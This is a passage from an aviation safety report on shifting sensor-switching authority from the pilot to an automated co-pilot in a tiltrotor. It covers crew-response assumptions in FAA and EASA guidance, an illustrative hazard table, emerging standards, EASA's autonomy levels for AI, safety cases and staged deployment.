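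| ARP4754B | Development of traditional aircraft | Requirements go to hardware and software, with the pilot's job as a given |
| ARP4761A | Safety assessment | Analysts describe how the crew will respond to each failure |

These assumptions fit the original tiltrotor cockpit fairly well, because the co-pilot advises and the pilot decides, but they fit less well when the co-pilot acts first. Rule 25.1302 still requires equipment that lets the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task", but somebody has to work out what kind of intervention is appropriate after the switch has happened.

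The European version of this rule leaves similar room for judgement. The guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* says that requirements about human abilities are open to a great deal of interpretation, and that findings may vary with the novelty of a system. A manufacturer with an unusual allocation should therefore discuss it with the authority before it builds a cockpit around its own interpretation.

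The traditional approach also uses the pilot as a fallback. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by Honeywell and SRI, observes that current safety assurance relies on automation handing authority back to a person when there is a problem. If a role change leaves nobody ready to take over, the automation has to handle the problem itself, and the manufacturer needs evidence that it can.

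### When a crew response counts as a mitigation

A hazard assessment can give a failure a lower severity rating because the crew is expected to deal with it. Before relying on a crew action, according to the FAA, the manufacturer should verify that:

- the system really provides the indication that the crew needs, in all the relevant conditions;
- the crew will recognise it;
- the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time.

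Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists make these judgements, and complex situations may require simulator or flight tests. If the crew can recognise the indication and the action does not cause excessive workload, the analysis may treat the action as successful. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so the analysis gives a crew response either full credit or none.

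Counting on the pilot's response can hide a large risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and would be catastrophic if the pilot did nothing. Analysts who assume the pilot will respond correctly may rate the failure as minor, and it then easily meets the limit for minor failures. But if pilots respond wrongly one time in ten, a catastrophe occurs once in a million flight hours, which is a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures. Boeing made this kind of assumption about how pilots of the 737 MAX would respond. Human reliability methods and simulated pilots cannot produce an error probability that the FAA would accept, but analysts can use them to identify doubtful responses.

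Neogi and colleagues list three reasons why a pilot may be unable to mitigate a failure: too little time, too little awareness of the situation, and faded skills. Some failures may also leave the pilot with nothing useful to do. For example, if the system that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails catastrophically, it is unclear how a pilot could recover.

Skill is the hardest of the three to test early, because pilots in a simulator trial have usually just finished their training. A pilot who has not chosen a sensor by hand for two years may do worse. To show that pilots keep the skill, a team would have to test pilots who have worked in the new role for some time, or require regular practice.

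### One reallocation traced through the assessment

The following example is this report's own, and its ratings are illustrative. It applies the FAA's severity scale for large aeroplanes to the tiltrotor, although a real tiltrotor would have its own certification rules. In the original cockpit, the co-pilot asks before it changes sensors, but in the changed cockpit it switches first and then informs the pilot, who has a control to restore the old sensor.

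| Failure during the approach | Original cockpit | Changed cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| GPS drifts, and the other two sensors are right | Minor, if the pilot agrees to the switch in time | Minor, without any action by the pilot |
| Lidar and the inertial unit share an error, and GPS is right | Minor, if the pilot refuses the switch | Catastrophic, unless the pilot restores GPS in time |
| The co-pilot's message does not appear | Major, because the pilot cannot approve a switch | Major, because the pilot does not know about the switch |
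| The co-pilot keeps switching between sensors | Cannot happen without repeated consent | Major (a new entry) |

The first row contains the argument for the change, since the aircraft no longer depends on a busy pilot to answer a question. In the third row, the rating stays the same but the reason for it changes. The FAA's guidance treats the loss of an alert as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

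In the second row, the old rating relied on the pilot's refusal, which no longer exists. Restoring GPS afterwards is a different action, and it has a deadline. Suppose the aircraft is moving sideways towards the wrong landing point at 5 metres per second and a building is 40 metres away. The pilot has eight seconds, but noticing the message takes three, comparing the position with the view outside takes four, and restoring GPS takes two. The pilot is a second too late, even if the aircraft responds instantly. In the original cockpit, the aircraft kept using the correct GPS position while the pilot thought about the question, so a slow answer did no harm in this case.

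If the assessors cannot count on the pilot to restore GPS, the failure becomes catastrophic, and its allowed probability falls by a factor of a million. Two independent sensor errors might still meet the limit, because if each occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, both occur in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if a fault in a shared power supply can upset both sensors once in ten million hours, the probability is a hundred times too high. Such a design also breaks the rule that no single failure, however rare, may cause a catastrophe.

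A technician could cause the same effect by loading the same wrong starting position into both sensors. The assessors cannot dismiss this risk by calculating that it is improbable, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to maintenance errors either. The designers could instead have each sensor take its starting position from a different source.

The comparison also casts doubt on the original rating. When lidar and the inertial unit share an error, the original co-pilot reports to the pilot that GPS is unreliable. Nothing in the cockpit shows that the other two are wrong, and in fog the pilot cannot check by looking outside. The pilot's refusal therefore fails the FAA's first check, and the second row may deserve a catastrophic rating in both cockpits. A team that examined only the changed cockpit could wrongly blame the whole problem on the change.

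Before approving the change, the team would need new evidence:

- an analysis of every part and data source that lidar and the inertial unit share;
- a trial in which the shared error surprises pilots, with measurements of how many restore GPS and how quickly;
- a test that the notice of a switch appears in all the relevant conditions;
- a proof that the co-pilot does not override a pilot who has restored a sensor;
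- a limit on how often the co-pilot may switch, and a test of that limit with a GPS signal that comes and goes.

A team that wants a fuller model of such a table could look at the demonstration assessments NASA published for electric aircraft in *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility* (Wasson, Neogi and colleagues, 2022).

### Standards for assumptions about crews

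After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two SAE committees, one on development and safety and one on human factors, to address how assessments treat crews. Neogi and colleagues explain that manufacturers already study crew responses using their own procedures, usually with a separate human factors team. But the industry has not agreed on how to validate these responses or how much justification is enough.

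An SAE subgroup began drafting a report for the hazard assessment stage, AIR7127 (*Human Considerations in Functional Hazard Assessments*), which was a draft in 2024. The European standards body EUROCAE has an equivalent subgroup, *WG-63 SG-2*. Its page lists ER-041, a report with almost the same title, as a draft with a target publication date of 30 June 2026. There is no sign that either has been issued.

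EASA acted sooner. In a proposed memorandum reported by FlightGlobal, it warned that pilots' behaviour may differ from what manufacturers assume during certification. It wrote that most applicants "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that their assumptions are valid, and called for at least a documented process with traceable evidence. *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, a summary of the memorandum, adds that it includes criteria for how closely to examine each assumption. EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) dates the memorandum's second issue to May 2023.

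The aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA has also written guidance. Its *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) gives a method for predicting crew errors before an aircraft enters service. GAMA submitted the document to the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities.

These documents matter most for new roles. When a crew's task has hardly changed for decades, assessors can look at how crews have performed it. Neogi and colleagues expect new human-machine teams to need many more assumptions that lack a long history to support them, so manufacturers will have to get the evidence from dedicated research. NASA's Automation Enabled Pilot studies are collecting some of this evidence for electric aircraft through simulations and operational evaluations.

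*A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety* (Thomas, 2025) presents another SAE report, AIR6913, which makes it easier to bring in STPA results by explaining how to use STPA alongside ARP4754B and ARP4761A. The report describes STPA as a supplement to the usual process. A list of unsafe control actions can therefore add entries and requirements to a hazard assessment, but the team still has to rate the failures.

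### What the what-if analysis should hand over

Safety assessors need more than the conclusion that one allocation performed better. The next table shows what the sensor analysis could give them.

| Item | Content for the sensor change | Use in the safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation tested | The co-pilot switches and then informs the pilot, who remains responsible for navigation | Defines the functions and the crew's tasks |
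| Assumptions about people | The pilot notices the message within three seconds | Supports or undermines an expected crew response |
| Assumptions about machines | Lidar and the inertial unit fail independently | Goes to the analysis of shared causes |
| Scenarios | GPS drift, a shared error, a signal that comes and goes, a busy radio | Shows which conditions the results cover |
| Unsafe cases | The aircraft follows a wrong position that two sensors share | Becomes an entry in the hazard assessment |
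| Unresolved conflicts | The pilot needs nine seconds to correct a switch but may have only eight | Needs a decision from the designers |
| Missing evidence | No trial has measured how often pilots notice a wrong switch | Goes into the test plan |

Designers often revise a role after the analysis, so the allocation needs a version number. Results for a co-pilot that switches immediately would not apply to the newer one with a five-second timeout, although both might appear in a project plan as "automatic sensor selection".

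A shared model can help keep the items consistent. Neogi and colleagues report that the AHMIIAS project used an architecture model as a central store of requirements, constraints and assumptions from design through to safety assessment. A team could link each hazard entry to the part of the model that supports it. The entry for a shared sensor error, for example, would link to the contract that keeps the sensor unchanged unless the pilot agrees. If a designer deleted that contract, the software could mark the severity rating as unsupported. Without the link, the old rating could remain in a separate document after the pilot had lost the veto. The links only help with assumptions that somebody has written down.

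Another advantage, according to Neogi and colleagues, is that a team can find out early which design decisions will make the later safety assessment difficult. The tiltrotor's designers would learn before writing any software that automatic switching requires much stronger evidence that the sensors are independent. They might then decide to let the co-pilot switch by itself at altitude, where there is time to correct a mistake, and to require consent near the ground. That version would need its own analysis, because the pilot would have to remember which rule applied.

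### What aviation guidance on AI asks about roles

EASA has also published AI guidance that classifies systems into six levels by how they share work with people. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, summarises these levels.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Provides machine learning support |
| 1B | Assists a person's thinking, like advanced automation support |
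| 2A | Cooperates by completing tasks when the operator demands them |
| 2B | Collaborates by taking the initiative, carrying out tasks and negotiating with people |
| 3A | Runs the operation while a person oversees it and can intervene |
| 3B | Runs the operation, and nobody can intervene |

To place a system on this scale, designers have to say who starts a task and whether a person can still intervene. At level 2A, the system helps users achieve their own goals. According to the paper, AI may stop being "just more automation" at the step from 2A to 2B, because today's cockpits contain nothing like level 2B.

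On this scale, the tiltrotor's original co-pilot is at about level 2A, since it changes sensors when the pilot agrees. The changed co-pilot takes the initiative, a feature of level 2B, so a modest change to the software could move the co-pilot across the most important boundary on the scale. However, the level does not show whether the pilot can intervene in time, so a system can meet the description of 3A but behave like 3B during the last eight seconds of a landing.

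The EUROCONTROL paper also offers 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness. Researchers have applied them to three prototypes, including an assistant for airport control towers that may take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The paper reports that design teams accepted the requirements and that they suited different levels of autonomy. Showing that the requirements improve safety would require a comparison with designs made without them.

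In 2024, the US FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. Neogi and colleagues cite it for questions that still need research, such as how to establish that an AI system behaves as its designers and safety assessors intend. They do not mention any rules in it for dividing work between humans and machines. Manufacturers in the United States must still meet the general rules on equipment failure and flight deck design, whether or not a system uses AI.

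### Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Ryan Conmy and colleagues take "acceptably safe" to mean that the risks of using the system in a particular environment are tolerable and that its developers have reduced them as far as practicable. The second condition affects role changes directly. If the tiltrotor's designers could easily keep requiring the pilot's consent for the last part of the approach, they would have to justify removing that requirement, even if the remaining risk were tolerable.

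Alves and colleagues propose such arguments for flights with fewer pilots, with simulation and model checking as part of the evidence. Each kind of result supports a different claim. A formal proof can support the claim that the co-pilot follows its switching rule, but showing that pilots notice a wrong switch in time requires a trial, and showing that two sensors will not fail together requires an analysis of the hardware.

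Ryan Conmy and colleagues also want safety cases to state who has which duties, because most leave this implicit. For the sensor change, the case would state who checks the starting positions before a flight, who is responsible for navigation after an automatic switch, and who reviews the records of past switches. For each duty, it would give evidence that the person has the time and information to perform it. A reviewer could then see whether one pilot had more duties than anyone could manage.

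A serious objection to using what-if results in this way is that a manufacturer may present an early model as proof that the aircraft is safe. A theorem or a thousand simulated flights can look more convincing than a human factors specialist's doubts. People who write safety cases also have a reason to overstate them, since Ryan Conmy and colleagues note that a safety case can provide some protection against blame after an accident.

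The objection is a good reason to limit what each model may support, and claims about how people behave should not rest on a model alone. The FAA similarly treats a design's meeting the numerical probability limits as some evidence of compliance, "but not necessarily sufficient" evidence, and analysts should justify their assumptions, data and methods. For a what-if result, the safety case could state the version of the allocation, the assumptions behind the result, and the observation that would overturn it.

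A good result from an early model is only a reason to run a trial. The safety case should also allow for a finding that the evidence is insufficient, as the European researchers concluded for airliners flown by one pilot while the other rests.

### Staged deployment

Neogi and colleagues write that no design assurance process will identify all the hazards of a complex system in an open environment, and that new divisions of work are especially likely to bring surprises. They propose introducing the aircraft in stages, beginning with public services that can accept more risk, such as fighting wildfires or bringing relief after a hurricane. The people exposed to the unknown risk should benefit substantially from the flights. Operators would collect data from the start to detect problems before they lead to accidents or even near misses.

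Small drones offer a partial precedent. US rules allow operators to apply for waivers, and the FAA has approved, case by case, some flights in which a few people supervise several drones. Neogi and colleagues expect more advanced operations of this kind to progress through similar steps, each giving the authorities more confidence and helping them write better rules.

Staged deployment is a sensible way to find surprises, but it cannot confirm that catastrophic failures are as rare as the rules require. After 10,000 flight hours without an accident, an operator could rule out, at the usual 5% significance level, only accident rates above about 1 in 3,300 hours. Early flights may also avoid the conditions that matter. A tiltrotor that fights forest fires seldom flies between tall buildings, so its GPS would rarely fail in the way that prompted the sensor change. Before carrying passengers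 over a city, the operator would need to fly the aircraft near buildings, either with no passengers aboard or with consent still required.

Monitoring is most useful when it tests the assumptions in the safety case. For the sensor change, the aircraft could record every automatic switch, how long the pilot took to look at the new position, and each time the pilot restored the old sensor. Suppose a pilot restores GPS and investigators find that lidar and the inertial unit had shared an error. An accident count would omit this flight because it ended safely, but the shared error shows that the assumption of independent sensors is wrong. The operator could decide beforehand that a single such case is enough to make the pilot's consent a requirement again.

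Manufacturers also need to look for patterns across operators. EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003* gives manufacturers of large aeroplanes guidance on analysing reported events that involve human interventions and could point to an unsafe condition. Pilots may not report a switch they corrected in two seconds, so automatic records would usefully supplement their reports.
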